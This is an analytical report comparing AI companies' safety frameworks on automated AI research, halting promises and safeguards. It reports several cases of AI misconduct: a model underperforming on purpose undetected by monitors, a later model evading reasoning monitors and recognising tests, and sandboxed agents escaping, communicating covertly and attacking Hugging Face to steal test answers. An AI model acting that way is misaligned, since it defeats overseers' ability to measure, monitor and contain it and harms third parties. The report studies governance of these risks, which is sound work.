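Test results inform OpenAI's determinations, but it makes them by "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". If a model seems likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI will start work on safeguards before making a formal finding. It also requires extra protection during development for models it forecasts will become Critical. It followed this approach with Astra's cyber capabilities.

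This reply answers much of the complaint about lateness, but it strengthens the complaint about measurement. OpenAI names no test for a superhuman research scientist. That leading indicator may not come first, because thousands of merely competent agents could greatly speed up research without any one of them being superhuman. And the more OpenAI relies on forecasts and overall judgement, the less an outsider can tell whether it should already have stopped. Early action depends on the company choosing to recognise the danger early, when a finding of Critical would hurt it most.

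### OpenAI's rulings from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2

The first models OpenAI assessed under version 2 were o3 and o4-mini, and it found both below High in all three categories. It then released stronger models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, without rating any of them High for self-improvement. In November 2026 it rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement. OpenAI has not rated any model Critical in that category.

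When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol, it introduced a new set of longer and more realistic test tasks. Models were approaching the top score on one of the older tests, Monorepo-Bench. Another, OPQA, contained some problems that models could not solve under the test conditions. Such problems make a model look weaker than it is, so any resulting error would have favoured a finding below High.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3, describes the five tests in the new set.

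| Test | What the model has to do | How OpenAI scores it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find and fix 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own experiments | Share of bugs solved |
| KernelGen 1P | Write fast low-level code for OpenAI's own chips | Correctness and speed against a baseline |
| NanoGPT | Train a small language model to a set standard faster, on one graphics processor | Share of the baseline training time saved |
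| PostTrainBench Lite | Turn a basic open model into a better one in five hours | Share of the gap to a professionally finished version closed |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve 72 machine-learning competition problems | Rank against a set of strong solutions |

OpenAI gives particular attention to debugging, which it considers a possible early sign of growing research ability. Bugs waste computing power and delay results, and experienced researchers needed hours or days to fix the ones in this test. The test also includes six tasks in which the model must rediscover, without hints, misaligned behaviour or faulty training environments from real experiments.

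GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 of the 41 bugs. OpenAI reported a clear improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol, but the score was still below its indicative threshold for High. The score is imprecise because there are so few tasks. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 88%, and a model could cross a threshold in that range by solving a few more bugs by chance.

On the NanoGPT test, the best human solution scores 72.38%, which means that it trains the model in about 28% of the baseline time, a speedup of 3.6 times. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI pointed out that tuning a small training run does not show that a model could design and operate one at the frontier, where mistakes cost far more and there are problems that never appear in small runs.

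The High threshold describes the effect on OpenAI's researchers, which none of the five tests directly measures. OpenAI's August figures on its own use of agents are more direct evidence of this effect. By quantity, each researcher already had more than one assistant, but OpenAI still compared the system to an intern rather than a mid-career engineer. A finding below High was therefore reasonable in September, though a company that gave more weight to quantity could have reached the opposite conclusion.

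A low score is also weaker evidence if a model can underperform on purpose, which makes a finding that a model is below a threshold less secure than a finding that it is above one. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to underperform in tests, the model did so without its monitors detecting it. This does not show that Astra held back on the self-improvement tests, and OpenAI treats all such scores as a lower bound on what a model can do.

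### GPT-6.2 Astra reaches High

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17, eleven weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra. Unlike its predecessor, GPT-6.2 Astra was rated High for self-improvement, while Sol was rated below High, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests the company used to assess the High threshold from other assessments included for information.

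OpenAI described GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model at this level that it was deploying externally. The wording leaves open whether an unreleased model that OpenAI was already using for its research had reached that level earlier.

In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) gave OpenAI credit for admitting that the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI had strengthened its monitoring and its checks for misalignment, but Mowshowitz did not expect these measures to be enough when it mattered most. One reason for doubt is that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read a model's written reasoning. It also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested.

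The rating has few immediate consequences because OpenAI already had to apply the High-standard security controls that it specifically requires. Models rated High for biology or cyber capabilities need the same controls, and GPT-6 Astra had reached High or above in both. The rating matters more as a warning about the next level, Critical. OpenAI created the High level so that, by the time a model reached it, the company would have made "significant progress" on the safety research, operations and security that Critical would demand.

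The automated AI researcher that OpenAI hopes to have by March 2028 would also come close to triggering the halt. It could fall short of the Critical threshold if it were no better than a good human scientist, but OpenAI would then have strong reasons to keep improving it. Unless OpenAI sets a Critical standard for self-improvement before it reaches this goal, its promise will require it to stop at about the time it succeeds.

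### Who outside OpenAI checked

In the 2023 beta, OpenAI promised that "qualified, independent third-parties" would audit its test results and the protections based on them. Version 2 is less firm. If OpenAI decides a model needs deeper testing, it will work with outside evaluators "when available and feasible". The Safety Advisory Group can also choose to ask independent experts for their opinion.

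Outsiders have examined the other two tracked categories more closely than self-improvement. According to the LessWrong critique, self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card without an external evaluator. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI again described only its own tests for self-improvement. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio tested that model's biological abilities, the security company Irregular tested its hacking abilities, and the UK's AISI studied whether people could monitor its reasoning.

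Outsiders would find some of these results hard to check from the published card, because the debugging test uses problems from OpenAI's private experiments and KernelGen uses the company's hardware. Both choices make the tests more realistic, and keeping the problems private also stops models from learning the answers in training. But to verify the results, an evaluator would need access to OpenAI's systems, similar to the access METR had at Anthropic. OpenAI has made a stronger promise about what it would do at the threshold, but it has given the public less independent evidence of how close its models are to reaching it.

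### The unfinished rewrite

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explained that the company needed a broader approach to combine monitoring, alignment and security throughout training as well as at deployment. OpenAI also planned to involve outside organisations. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the rewrite was already under way because models were approaching or reaching the framework's Critical levels, which had been only hypothetical.

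OpenAI gave no date for the new version and did not mention the self-improvement thresholds. Three months later, it rated GPT-6.2 using the same three categories and the same High and Critical levels, which suggests that version 2 was still in force. The new version could strengthen the promise on self-improvement by setting out safeguards that outsiders can check and stating what a halt would cover. It could also end the promise in its present form, because the instruction to halt applies only until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard. After that, OpenAI would have to meet whatever standard it had chosen.

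OpenAI (2026) published a second policy that touches on this risk, the Frontier Governance Framework, on May 28. It explains how OpenAI's practices fit new legal requirements, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. The document covers loss of control, a danger OpenAI associates with self-improving AI, along with incident response, model reporting and outside expert input. When OpenAI announced the document, it did not list self-improvement as a separate risk or mention any new duty to halt. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law.

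## Google DeepMind's framework and its findings on Gemini

Google DeepMind, which builds Google's Gemini models, makes no promise to halt comparable to OpenAI's, though it once made a weaker one. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, it wrote that it "would put on hold" development or deployment, or take other steps, if a model neared a dangerous capability before safeguards were ready. It softened this wording in February 2025 and removed it that September. The current framework instead restricts how Google may use a model that can automate AI research, including inside the company. When Google assessed Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, it found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole.

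### Two thresholds, reworded twice

Google calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, or CCLs. Each describes the minimum capability a model would need to open a path to severe harm if nobody added safeguards. AI research has had two CCLs from the start, one for acceleration and one for full automation. Google DeepMind (2024) first defined them, and Google DeepMind (2025) revised the definitions in version 2.0. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) changed the definitions again, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) left them unchanged.

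| Version | Acceleration | Full automation | Putting work on hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | Could significantly accelerate research, for example "improving the pace of algorithmic progress by 3X" | "fully automate the AI R&D pipeline at a fraction of human labor costs" | Google DeepMind "would" do this or add other protocols |
| 2.0 (February 2025) | "AI progress substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" | "fully automate the AI R&D pipeline at a competitive cost" | A response plan "may involve" it |
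| 3.0 (September 2025) and 3.1 (April 2026) | "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates" | "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost | No mention |

The earlier 3X threshold measures the pace of algorithmic progress alone, while the 2x threshold that replaced it measures the overall pace, which also depends on computing power. By the figures in Anthropic's policy, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress while computing power grows as usual doubles the overall pace, so the two thresholds are equivalent.

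Version 3.0 removed the number. A company improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, as METR estimated for Anthropic, would be very close to the example in version 2.0. Under version 3.0, nobody outside Google could say whether that counts as "substantially accelerating". Version 3.0 also removed the dates from the baseline. If Google compares each model with the recent past, a gradual acceleration could become part of the baseline for the next model.

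A smaller edit to the definition may matter more. Under version 2.0, a model reached the acceleration level if it "can or has been used" to speed up AI development. Since version 3.0, only "has been used" counts, so a model reaches the level only after Google has used it and progress has sped up. This is hard to reconcile with the framework's rule that Google must approve the safeguards before it uses such a model widely for research.

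By contrast, AI should now reach the automation level sooner, because it only has to do the work for about what people cost. In 2024, it had to do the work for a fraction of that. The phrase "any team" is ambiguous. It most naturally means that the model could replace every team, but if replacing a single team were enough, the model would reach the threshold much earlier.

### When Google has to check

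Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each CCL, to flag a model that might reach the CCL before the next full assessment. If a model crosses the alert threshold, Google analyses the risk and draws up a response plan. The plan is usually to add safeguards, but if Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL, it can move the alert threshold instead.

For most dangers, Google has to assume that someone else might try harder than its own testers to draw out a model's abilities. It doesn't expect this for AI research, because no outside group is likely to put much more effort into it than Google. It therefore allows itself to use evidence about its own progress as well as test results. This is sensible and could give warning before a model formally reaches the acceleration level, but it also means that some of the best evidence is inside the company.

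Google DeepMind originally aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Effective compute rises sixfold in about six months at the 35-fold yearly growth Anthropic estimated in 2024. Version 2.0 replaced the schedule with a plan to test "regularly". In version 3.1, the clearest deadline for a full assessment is a new model's first release outside Google, though Google can exempt small, low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers.

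Google also assesses risk during development "as appropriate". But it has no equivalent deadline for assessing a model it uses only internally, even though automated AI research is most dangerous in internal use.

### What a model past the threshold would need

At first, the framework treated automated AI research as a form of misuse. The danger was that someone would get hold of a Gemini model and use it to build other dangerous AI, so the main protection was security against theft. Version 2.0 recommended a level on RAND's scale for each threshold, and later versions kept both recommendations:

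- **Acceleration** calls for Security Level 3, which may include measures to stop any one person from reaching the weights alone. Google did not go higher because it expects the speedup to come from models built into a company's workflows, so a thief with only the weights would gain less.
- **Full automation** calls for Security Level 4, which may add stronger isolation of the weights and better-protected data centres. A thief with enough computing power could use such a model to reach far more dangerous capabilities quickly.

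These are stricter than the "Security Level 2+" that version 3.1 recommends for models that could help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation.

The second requirement is a safety case, a structured argument that safeguards have reduced the risk of severe harm to an acceptable level. For AI research, Google would develop safeguards such as limiting what the model can access, monitoring it and training it to behave as intended. It would then test those safeguards by attacking them, and estimate how likely the model, or a person misusing it, is to get around them. A governance body inside Google must find the case adequate before the deployment goes ahead.

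Under version 2.0, this review applied only before a model became generally available. Version 3.0 extended it to large-scale internal deployment. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that models at these levels might act in ways nobody had directed, and that companies would probably build them into AI development.

Version 3.1 replaced "large scale" with "high-risk" and gave automating AI research as an example. This is an improvement because a single agent with access to a company's security systems could do serious damage, and because Google can no longer avoid the review by arguing that its use of a model is small.

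The rule on internal use is the strongest part of the framework. OpenAI's promise to halt leaves open whether it could keep using a Critical model to design a successor. Google's rule would forbid that use until Google had approved a safety case.

However, neither requirement directly limits how fast research may go. Google DeepMind acknowledged this in version 2.0, writing that these thresholds "may require measures beyond security and deployment mitigations" for safety work and social institutions to keep up with AI. It was researching what those measures might be. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 omit that passage and include no such measures.

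### What became of the promise to put work on hold

The 2024 promise applied when a model passed the early warning tests before suitable safeguards were ready. Google DeepMind would then put further deployment or development on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests, so it could have kept the promise without stopping. But either step was meant to ensure that no model reached a CCL without appropriate security, and that Google DeepMind did not deploy a model that had reached a CCL unless appropriate safeguards were in place.

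In version 2.0, the company said that if available safeguards were not enough, its plan "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold" while it prepared better ones. It did not commit to a pause.

Version 3.0 dropped the sentence. Flynn and colleagues did not mention this when they announced the new version, which they called Google's "most comprehensive approach yet". Anthropic's removal of its own promise five months later caused a public argument, partly because the company announced and defended the change. Google had much less to retract, since it had never promised an unconditional pause.

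Versions 3.0 and 3.1 set conditions under which Google will accept the risk of continuing with a model that has reached a CCL for AI research. The condition on deployment safeguards applies to external release and certain internal uses, but "not further development". The security condition has no such exemption, so on a strict reading, a model with inadequate security would fail Google's test for further development as well as for release.

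This is the closest thing to a duty to stop that remains. Version 3.0 presented the conditions as examples, and version 3.1 made them firmer by deleting the words "for example". But Google does not say what it would do if a model failed to meet them. Google can also meet the security condition in several ways, including by judging that its existing protections are adequate.

If Google found that a new Gemini model could do the work of any of its research teams, but Google could not write a convincing safety case, version 3.1 of the framework would bar it from releasing the model or letting it run AI research. Google could keep training the model as long as it considered the weights secure, and its staff could keep building a more capable one by other means. If the model posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google would "aim to" share relevant information with governments.

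### Measures that depend on other developers

Since version 2.0 of the framework, Google has said that the value of some safeguards depends on what the rest of the industry does. It recommends Security Level 4 for full automation but emphasises that this level "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole". It considers its security recommendations "of limited social utility" unless others follow them too, because securing one company's weights achieves little if a thief can steal an equally capable model from another.

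Google does not say it will wait for its rivals before applying Level 4. The passage seems to give reason to doubt that Google would apply such costly security alone, but it leaves the company free to do so or to wait.

Under the security condition, Google may accept security below its own recommendation if, for example, it matches or exceeds what other developers apply to similar models. Anthropic no longer promises unilaterally to protect a model at its AI research threshold from states. If Anthropic kept such a model under weaker security, Google could cite that as a reason to do the same. Unlike OpenAI, Google would not have to announce that it had lowered its standard or show that its safeguards were still better than the other company's.

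Google's safety cases for AI research are less exposed to this problem. For weapons and cyberattacks, Google can argue that releasing a model adds little risk because a similar, less protected model is already public. Google was right to leave that factor out of its list for AI research, because a rival's self-improving AI would not make Google's any easier to control.

### Misalignment joins AI research

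Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which sit below the CCLs and cover harm that is "significant" but not "severe". A model that reaches a TCL goes through a lighter version of the same process, with an assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards but no full safety case.

One of the two TCLs concerns a model that understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Google put this level in the same category as the two CCLs for AI research, merging the previously separate sections on AI research and misalignment. The merger makes sense because a model that does much of a company's research has many chances to tamper with its successors.

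Versions 2.0 and 3.0 already had a level almost identical to the stealth level, called Instrumental Reasoning Level 1. In version 3.0, Google described it as illustrative and did not connect it to any decision about acceptable risk. Google must now periodically assess the danger from a model that reaches the stealth level, including the danger from high-risk internal use. If the risk is unacceptable, Google must add safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

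The earlier versions also had a second level, for a model that could undermine human control even while people or automated systems monitored its reasoning. Google proposed only further research for that level, not a safeguard. Version 3.1 leaves the level out, so the framework no longer has a separate threshold for when such monitoring, its main example of a safeguard, would stop working.

### What Google has reported about Gemini

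The framework does not require Google to publish its findings on each model, and the timing of its reports has drawn criticism. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a safety report. Fortune (2025) considered this a breach of commitments Google made at the White House in July 2023, when it agreed to publish such reports for major models more powerful than any then available. Google published a report some weeks later, which an AI governance expert called "meager" and "worrisome" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*).

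Google said in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated that May, that it would publish a detailed technical report only after the 2.5 series became generally available. People could therefore use a preview for weeks or months before they could read the full evidence on its safety. The delay was still an issue in August, when British lawmakers accused the company of a "breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

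Google then began to write more about its assessments. In November 2025, it published its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), a separate document on the framework, with AI research as one of four main areas of risk. The report on Gemini 4 Argon is more than 90 pages long. It also appeared much closer to the model's release. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model on September 30, Google opened it to developers, businesses and consumers on October 13, and the report is dated October.

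Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has two main findings on AI research:

- "There is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D".
- Some components of AI research "are getting automated, but humans remain involved".

Together, the two findings imply that Google had reached neither of its thresholds. The first rules out a substantial acceleration, and the second rules out full automation. The findings are compatible because the steps that AI has not sped up can limit the speed of the whole process.

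The finding contrasts with developments at Google's rivals. That same October, METR was completing its assessment of the acceleration at Anthropic, and in November OpenAI rated a model High for self-improvement. Google may have been getting less out of AI in its own research, or it may have used a higher threshold for what counts as significant. The framework gives no figure for a substantial acceleration, so readers cannot tell how much more acceleration would change Google's conclusion.

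The finding was also soon out of date. On October 28, fifteen days after Argon became widely available, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced a newer model as Google's strongest, with state-of-the-art ability on long tasks. That ability directly affects how much research a model can do without help. Version 3.1 requires Google to assess a new frontier model before its first general release, so Google could not rely on its conclusions about Argon alone.

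### Who decides, and who checks

In version 2.0, Google DeepMind named three internal councils that might approve a response plan. One of them, the AGI Safety Council, would also review how the company carried out the framework. Version 3.0 replaced the names with phrases such as "the appropriate governance function". Version 3.1 added a one-paragraph governance section that mentions clearly allocated responsibilities and "escalation procedures" but names no person or body.

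A member of the GovAI team criticised this section in a review titled *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The reviewer welcomed the TCLs and the stronger security for misuse risks, but objected that readers could not tell who makes which decisions, who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. The reviewer also called the definition of the stealth level "notably vague" and noted that Google had not said which tests it would use to apply it.

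The criticism of the governance section is justified, especially since version 2.0 named the bodies involved. Leaving them out matters most for AI research because, if a safety case failed, the people wanting to use the model would be Google's own staff, and outsiders do not know who could overrule them.

The review also found little external accountability. Google may involve outside experts "as needed", but does not commit to when it would do so or what they would see. The Argon report shows that Google does use outside testers, with separate subsections on independent external testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. The chapter on loss of control, which includes AI research, has no such subsection, which suggests that outsiders have examined this risk less closely. OpenAI's system cards have a similar gap.

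Outsiders can review a safety case without much help from the company. For *Lessons from External Review*, six people each spent about a day a week for three months reviewing a Google DeepMind safety case. The company clarified the case's main claim and could comment on a draft, but otherwise had little involvement. An outside review of a safety case about automated AI research would probably need more cooperation, because Google intends to rely partly on private evidence about its own progress.

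The framework does not require any such review. Google DeepMind lists version 3.1 as the latest, and the Argon report still uses that version's system of tracked and critical levels. But the report groups AI research and misalignment under a new heading, "Loss of Control", and Google may organise the next version the same way.

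## What the other signatories of the Seoul commitments say about automated AI research

Anthropic and OpenAI published their frameworks before any government had asked the industry for one, but many other developers wrote theirs to keep a promise made at the AI summit in Seoul. Nine companies besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published a framework. Four of them set a threshold for automated AI research, and none promises to halt outright when a model reaches it.

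### What the companies agreed to in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on May 21, 2024. The sixteen original signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. They promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA joined later.

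The commitments are voluntary. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, keeps a copy of the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain how it would keep risks below them, and describe what it would do if a model reached one. "In the extreme", the companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards can keep the risks below the thresholds.

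The Seoul commitments include a promise to stop, which covers training as well as release, but each company chooses its own thresholds. The company should take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", and people should be able to tell whether a model has breached a threshold. The commitments name no particular danger, so a company can comply without mentioning automated AI research. They also apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company some way behind the frontier may never have a model they cover.

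Signatories may change their approach if they publicly explain why. Google arguably failed to do this when it silently removed its sentence about putting work on hold.

### Who published, and what METR found

By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six that had not: all three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI), Inflection AI in the United States, Mistral AI in France, and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. The other two were IBM, which had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

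Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu were original signatories, so they had missed the Paris deadline. They also showed little sign of catching up. The March 2025 edition of METR's comparison already covered the same twelve companies.

The December 2025 edition, the latest, checks each framework for nine elements. All twelve companies describe safeguards for deployment, some form of accountability and a process for updating the policy. METR found the more demanding elements in fewer frameworks, with conditions for halting development in eight and plans to draw out a model's full abilities during testing in seven. The frameworks from Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI had no conditions for halting development, although all four companies had agreed in Seoul not to develop a model whose risks they could not control.

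METR recorded whether an element was present, not how strong it was. NVIDIA is one of the eight because it mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", though the phrase doesn't specify when a pause would be necessary. The count is also out of date because Anthropic, Meta and xAI have since rewritten the relevant passages.

### Nine frameworks compared

The table's entries for Magic, G42, NVIDIA, Naver and Cohere are based on the passages that METR quotes. Microsoft's definition is the 2025 wording.

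| Company | Is automated AI research a threshold? | Definition | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | Replaces human researchers and fully automates the creation of dangerous frontier models | Safeguards, and no release without them |
| Magic | Yes | Dramatically accelerates growth in effective compute, or replaces high-level researchers | Safeguards, with a pause "in the worst case" |
| Meta | Yes, under loss of control | Does the work of a senior research engineer, or substantially accelerates AI progress | Safeguards, and no further development unless the risk is acceptable |
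| Microsoft | Yes, under advanced autonomy | Fully automates AI research at a fraction of the cost of human labour | Safeguards, and a pause if they are not enough |
| xAI | No, but it tracks loss of control | None | Proceeds only if it judges the overall risks acceptable |
| Naver | No, but it tracks loss of control | None | Deploys only with effective safeguards |
| G42 | No | None | None for AI research; pauses development if security falls short for biological or cyber threats |
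| NVIDIA | No | None | None for AI research; unspecified "mechanisms to pause" |
| Cohere | No | None | None |

Magic, a start-up that builds AI for programming, also promises to stop developing its models if they score above 50% on a public coding test called LiveCodeBench before it has adequate tests for dangerous abilities. The halt would last until those tests are ready. The others do not mention stopping because they do not know whether a model is dangerous, and most developers promise to act only once they have evidence of danger.

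Some of the omissions reflect a company's position in the industry. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, calls its list of biological and cyber threats an initial one. It presumes that a model is below a threshold if it scores worse than an outside model already known to be below that threshold. METR notes that Cohere and NVIDIA concentrate on risks in particular uses, such as discrimination, and not only on catastrophes. A company that expects to trail the most advanced developers has less reason to fear that its own models will set off runaway progress, though it could still automate its research later with methods others discovered.

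### Amazon: no release, but no halt

Amazon sets a separate threshold for automated AI research, alongside those for weapons and hacking. A model crosses it if it can replace human researchers and automate every step of creating new frontier models, from research to deployment. Those new models must also pose a severe risk, for example by speeding up the development of weapons or hacking methods.

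This threshold comes very late. A model that doubled the pace of Amazon's research while people still directed the work would not meet it. Claude would probably have fallen short of it even in November 2026, when Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold, because people were still directing most of Anthropic's research a few months earlier. Unlike Google, which has alert thresholds, Amazon sets no lower level to warn that a model is getting close.

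If a new model crossed the threshold, the staff who ran the tests would report the result to the senior vice president for the team that built the model, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. Amazon would then add protections and test whether they worked, and its senior leaders would decide whether to release the model. If the protections are inadequate, Amazon says it "will not deploy the model" until it has better ones.

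Amazon does not promise to stop training at any point in this process. It presents its framework as consistent with what it endorsed in Seoul, but the framework covers only the deployment half of the Seoul clause.

It is also doubtful whether the bar on deployment covers Amazon's own researchers. Amazon mostly writes about models that it will not release "publicly", and it designs its safety measures to stop malicious users from drawing out a dangerous ability. That approach suits weapons, because few legitimate users need a model to explain how to make one. But many legitimate users would value a model's ability to do research. Amazon could make the model refuse such work for customers and keep an unrestricted version for its own laboratory.

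Amazon does test its models for the ability to automate AI research. Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) assessed Nova Premier, then the company's most capable multimodal model, for this ability as well as for weapons and hacking. They used automated benchmarks, attempts by experts to misuse the model, and studies of how much it helps people. Amazon later assessed a newer model, Nova 2.0 Lite, in the same three areas. Nova Premier's answers also help train smaller models, so it already contributes to AI development in a limited way, but this is far below Amazon's threshold.

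### Microsoft and Meta: pauses that depend on safeguards

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) contains the clearest promise to stop among the nine. If Microsoft identifies a risk that it "cannot sufficiently mitigate", it will "pause development and deployment" until better safeguards exist. The promise covers AI research because the capabilities Microsoft tracks include advanced autonomy, the ability to complete expert-level tasks alone, "including AI research and development".

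In the 2025 version of Microsoft's framework, which METR quotes, a model was High for autonomy if it could do several days' worth of general human work, or the vast majority of coding tasks as well as an expert. The best models were approaching this in 2026, when METR measured Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours (two working days) or more. A model was Critical if it could "fully automate the AI R&D pipeline at a fraction of human labor costs". Google DeepMind used the same words in 2024 and later relaxed them. Under this definition, a model that did all the research for the same price as human staff would not be Critical, however fast it worked.

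Microsoft assesses models that fall under frontier AI laws. It also assesses models, including other companies', that it has fine-tuned with more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. This leaves another gap, because Microsoft could automate much of its own research with an outside model that it had barely modified, and the fine-tuning rule would not require an assessment.

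In its first framework, published in February 2025, Meta promised to "stop development" of a model at the critical threshold. That version treated automated AI research only as something that might strengthen a model's other abilities. In April 2026, Meta replaced it with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which covers automated AI research under a new category, loss of control. One of its scenarios is that AI development speeds up until new capabilities appear faster than the company can evaluate them.

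Meta first checks whether a model can consistently complete software tasks that take a professional two hours or more. If it can, Meta tests whether the model can do research tasks typical of a senior research engineer at the company, or whether AI progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Google uses almost the same phrase without defining it, but Meta explains what it would count as acceleration:

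- A model reaches the top of the scale on public benchmarks within six months of their release.
- This happens in several fields, such as mathematics, scientific knowledge and long tasks for agents.
- In each field, it happens with at least two of the latest benchmarks within 18 months.

Outsiders could check much of this themselves, unlike the evidence that Anthropic and Google rely on. The measure is still rough. Models may quickly score well on a benchmark because it was too easy, or because a company trained its model on similar questions. The measure also does not show whether AI caused the acceleration.

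Meta announced its new framework as "significantly updated and more rigorous", but the change log records that the measure for the critical threshold changed from "Stop" to the softer-sounding "Develop with Mitigations". The practical difference is smaller than the labels suggest, because the old version let Meta resume once it had found adequate safeguards, and the new one lets it continue only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. The new version does drop a requirement that Meta pause while it investigated whether a catastrophe was really possible.

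The new version also covers more models. Previously, a model was critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, which Meta now defines as being an essential controlling factor. Now a model is critical if its continued development could "substantially contribute" to such a scenario, meaning that the model is a material factor. For automated AI research, this is an improvement, because no single model is likely to be the only possible cause of runaway progress.

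Meta's Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk assign the risk levels. In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, the first under the new framework, Meta judged that the remaining risks of using Muse Spark in its Meta AI assistant, including loss of control, were acceptable.

### xAI: no threshold for AI research

xAI, which makes the Grok models and is now part of SpaceX, has revised its framework without adding a threshold for AI research. xAI (2025) covered two broad categories in its December version, malicious use and loss of control. xAI (2026) lists four in the version that took effect on June 30: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

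xAI gives no direct reason for leaving AI research out, but it explains why it says little about loss of control. It calls the exact scenarios "speculative and difficult to precisely specify". It argues that many of them assume the AI has other dangerous abilities, such as the hacking skills needed to copy itself to other computers or prevent a shutdown. xAI already tracks those abilities as part of its work on misuse.

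This is a reasonable argument about an AI that escapes, but it does not address the worry about speed. A model could accelerate research beyond a company's ability to test the results while doing exactly what its users asked. It would not need to hack anything, so a test of hacking skills would give no warning.

xAI's definition of loss of control leaves out the same danger. It closely follows the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which describes people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The code, as METR quotes it, goes on to list possible sources of the risk, among them self-improvement and AI that autonomously creates or improves other AI models. xAI does not include that list.

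xAI's wording on halting is now broader than Amazon's. xAI promises to proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, a rule that also comes almost word for word from the EU code. But xAI does not say what degree of research automation would be unacceptable, so the rule has no clear trigger for this danger. The only firm deadline for a full assessment of a model that xAI uses only internally is once a year. OpenAI illustrates its Critical threshold with a new generation every four weeks, and at that pace 13 generations could pass in a year.

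An earlier xAI framework, which METR quotes, allowed the release of a model only if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. That limit was lenient, and MASK measures honesty rather than the ability to do research, so a model that could build its own successor might have passed. The 2026 section on loss of control names no test or pass mark.

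## OpenAI's training slowdown of August 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI slowed its training under its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. This was the first well-documented case of a leading developer doing so. OpenAI acted because of hacking rather than AI research automation. Its models had broken into another company's systems in July, and in August it found that a new model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyber capabilities. The episode is still relevant to self-improving AI because the framework's instruction to halt is the same for both dangers.

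### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep the models off the internet. In July, agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. About 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages through a channel they were not supposed to have, and about 700 joined the attack, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that tracks whether OpenAI keeps the commitments it made when it restructured. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

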